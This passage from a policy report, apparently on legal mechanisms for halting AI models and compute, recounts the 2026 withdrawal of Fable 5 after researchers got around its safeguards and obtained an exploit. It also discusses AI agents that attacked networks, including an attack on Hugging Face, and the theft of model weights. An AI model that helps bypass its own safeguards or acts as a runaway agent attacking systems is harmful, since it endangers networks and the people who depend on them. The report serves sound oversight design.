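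A halt stops this copy of the model but not any others the thief has made. The harm to innocent people is small if the accusation is right, but a dishonest developer could accuse a start-up with a similar model to put it out of business. The provider should block outgoing traffic and freeze the storage before it contacts the customer, because the thief may need only half an hour to copy the weights elsewhere. In the case of the unreported training run, the provider should contact the customer first, since asking does little harm.

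### The order to withdraw Fable 5

The closest real example of a halt to a widely used model began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners to defend computer networks.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on June 11. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

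Accounts of what followed differ. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence "until further notice" before transferring either model to any foreign country or "foreign person". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

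The order did not bar Americans from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) interprets it as covering foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

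On June 26, the Commerce Department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the order was an overreaction. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks had described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials had to decide before these tests were complete, but a few days of joint testing would probably have settled much of the disagreement.

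The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who prompts a model receives an answer but never the model's weights or code, and that export officials had classified cloud computing as a service outside their rules. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a plausible legal framework, but he too doubts that remote use of a model is an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later confirmed there had been no interagency review and told Congress that none was required.

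#### Whether the clouds had to act

Lutnick addressed the order to Anthropic alone. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets export officials tell a specific company that it needs a licence. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their managed services.

About four hours after the order arrived, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot programming assistant the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement. Neither company mentioned receiving an order itself.

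The clouds may still have had little choice. American export rules also penalise companies that knowingly help someone else violate them, so a cloud that kept serving Fable 5 would have taken a legal risk, at least if remote access counts as an export. The clouds also needed Anthropic's permission to sell its model.

#### What customers lost

Customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and some may not have known they were using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for the models in sales software, programming tools and automated workflows. It also warned that switching to another model might require new checks on data handling and compliance with industry rules, so even a company with a substitute ready could face a delay.

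The order also hurt computer security, which it was meant to improve. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

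One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reported that the complaint described Fable 5 as integral to Legion's platform. That claim is striking because the model had been on sale for only three days, and a court might ask why Opus 4.8 wasn't an adequate substitute.

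The British MP Al Carns said hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5, but no hospital seems to have confirmed this or reported harm to patients. June 2026 is a mild test because the model had been on the market for only a short time. If the government had withdrawn a model that hospitals had used for a year, staff might have forgotten how to do the work without it, and the older models might no longer have been available.

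#### What a second order to the clouds would have added

Anthropic complied within hours, so a parallel order to its compute providers would have added almost nothing. That order would have mattered only if Anthropic had refused.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could then have disabled Fable 5 on their managed services and left other models running. That would have affected a large part of Anthropic's business, since nearly half its revenue comes from resale through cloud marketplaces. But Anthropic also serves customers directly from rented machines, where the provider can't ordinarily isolate one model. To stop Fable 5 there, the providers would have had to cut off whole clusters or accounts, which would probably also have taken down Opus 4.8, the customers' substitute for Fable 5.

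Under a sensible law, the first order would therefore go to the developer, and a second would go to the providers only if the developer disobeyed, had lost control of the model or couldn't be found. The second order should name the machines to halt if anyone knows which they are.

The other duties would have worked worse. Amazon, which gave the warning, is also Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Under a monitoring duty with heavy penalties, it might have felt obliged to disable Fable 5 on its own service that Thursday, over flaws that weaker models could also find. Amazon instead took its evidence to officials, which was probably the right division of work, even if the officials then handled it badly.

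### Graded steps

Graded responses help most when the evidence is incomplete. A provider or authority could start with a question, then refuse new capacity, slow or isolate the workload, and halt it only if these steps fail. It should also be able to skip steps:

- For the unreported training run, it should start with a question and a deadline.
- For the network attack, it should block the sandboxes' outgoing connections at once, which leaves the machines and their evidence intact.
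- For the stolen weights, it should freeze the account before asking anything.
- For the popular model, the developer should first try to block the dangerous kind of request.

The last approach resembles how the Fable 5 dispute ended. When the new filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. If officials had asked for such a filter and allowed a few days to put it in place, most customers might never have noticed the problem.

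A developer can also restrict a powerful model to vetted customers. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in late June at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The restriction did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face about two weeks later, because OpenAI was running that model in an internal test.

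Officials need a way to choose between steps. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It has four criteria: how much ability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. The Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. The scale could make emergency orders less arbitrary, but it doesn't cover runaway agents or stolen weights. A regulator would also want independent experts to check the scores companies give their own models.

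### Saving work and warning users

If a developer saves its training progress every three hours, an abrupt halt destroys an average of an hour and a half of work, worth $180,000 for the 40,000-chip run. A short warning would let the developer save first and avoid most of that loss, and is usually worth giving when the only suspected violation is a missing report. But idle machines cost the developer $2.9 million a day, so a quick decision would save it far more than a warning would.

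The developer's own software has to save the checkpoint, so the provider can't get it saved without telling the developer. If the provider suspects theft, it should block outgoing traffic before warning the developer, or give no warning at all.

Hospitals and other dependent users need separate warning before a shutdown. A compute provider sees only the developer's account, so the developer would have to keep a list of customers for whom an interruption could endanger lives, with emergency contacts and a tested substitute for each. An authority could then give those customers a day to switch while it blocked everyone else. This works if hospital use adds little to the danger. If the model itself is attacking networks, officials may have to choose between letting the attack continue and cutting off hospitals before they can switch.

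### Time limits, reasons and appeals

A temporary hold should end automatically unless an authority presents evidence for renewing it. Lutnick's order had no end date, and the controls lasted 18 days. A three-day limit would have forced officials to show by Monday evening why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models they had not restricted. British officials already work to such a deadline when a bank asks for consent to a suspicious payment.

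When the deadline passes, the training run and the popular model should restart, because long delays hurt people who may have done nothing wrong. An account with a false identity should stay frozen until a real customer comes forward. The Modal customer could get its sandboxes back as soon as it protected them with a password.

Written reasons would help the developer fix the fault as well as challenge the order. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members asked the Commerce Department for its evidence. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade officials to lift the restriction, and who would decide. One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.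 The government could answer all these questions in an order of a page or two and put any secret evidence in a separate annex for the developer's security-cleared staff and a reviewing judge.

Ordinary lawsuits are too slow a way to challenge such an order. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A standing panel with a judge and technical advisers could aim to rule within 48 hours. It should hear from dependent customers as well as the developer, because the developer might prefer to settle quietly with the government. With thousands of businesses affected, one representative would have to speak for most of them.

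An appeal matters most for the training run and the popular model. It is also the main protection for a start-up that a competitor has falsely accused of using stolen weights.

### Compensation and rehearsals

A developer can't recover the time lost to a wrongful halt, even if it wins a quick appeal. If an authority wrongly halted the 40,000-chip run for three days, the idle machines alone would cost about $8.6 million. The government should generally pay when its order was wrong, since neither the provider nor the developer chose the halt. That would also give officials a reason to check their evidence, though a department with a small budget might become too reluctant to act. A separate fund, paid for by a levy on large developers and providers, would reduce that reluctance.

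Fully compensating every user of a popular model could be unaffordable. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and no fund could assess every lost hour. A fund could instead refund subscriptions and reserve larger payments for hospitals and businesses that can document their losses. The Modal customer in the network attack would have a weak claim for a short interruption because it had left its sandboxes open to anyone.

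Rehearsals are the cheapest of these safeguards and would help in every case. Hugging Face was attacked over a weekend and Anthropic received its order on a Friday evening, so a drill on a weekday morning would show little about how a provider would cope. A useful drill would start without warning, use a dummy account, and measure how long the provider took to verify the message, find the right machines, cut them off and restore them. Hospitals should practise switching to another model or working without one. Drills should also include forged orders, because someone impersonating an official could otherwise get a competitor's or a hospital's service cut off.

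### When minutes matter

The Hugging Face agents averaged roughly four to six actions a minute over the weekend. At that rate, they would have taken another 1,000 to 1,500 in the four hours between the order to Anthropic and AWS's notice. Anthropic spent part of that time deciding how to comply, and a rehearsed procedure might cut the delay to minutes. But someone would still have to notice the attack, identify the machines and decide what to do.

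Legislators could authorise automatic action in narrow circumstances. If a verified victim sent an electronically signed notice and the provider's traffic logs matched it, software could block connections from the named machines to that victim for an hour while people investigated. A mistake would affect only that traffic, and only briefly. But the agents could move to another cloud, and attackers might send false notices to disconnect their victims from security services.

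Automatic blocking would do little in the other urgent cases. A thief can copy stolen weights before anyone reports the theft. A provider cannot tell from traffic logs whether a popular model has become dangerous enough to justify interrupting service to hospitals. If an AI system attacks from an unknown developer's account, the provider running it may have no warning. Only the developer is likely to recognise its own model quickly, and OpenAI took days to recognise its own.
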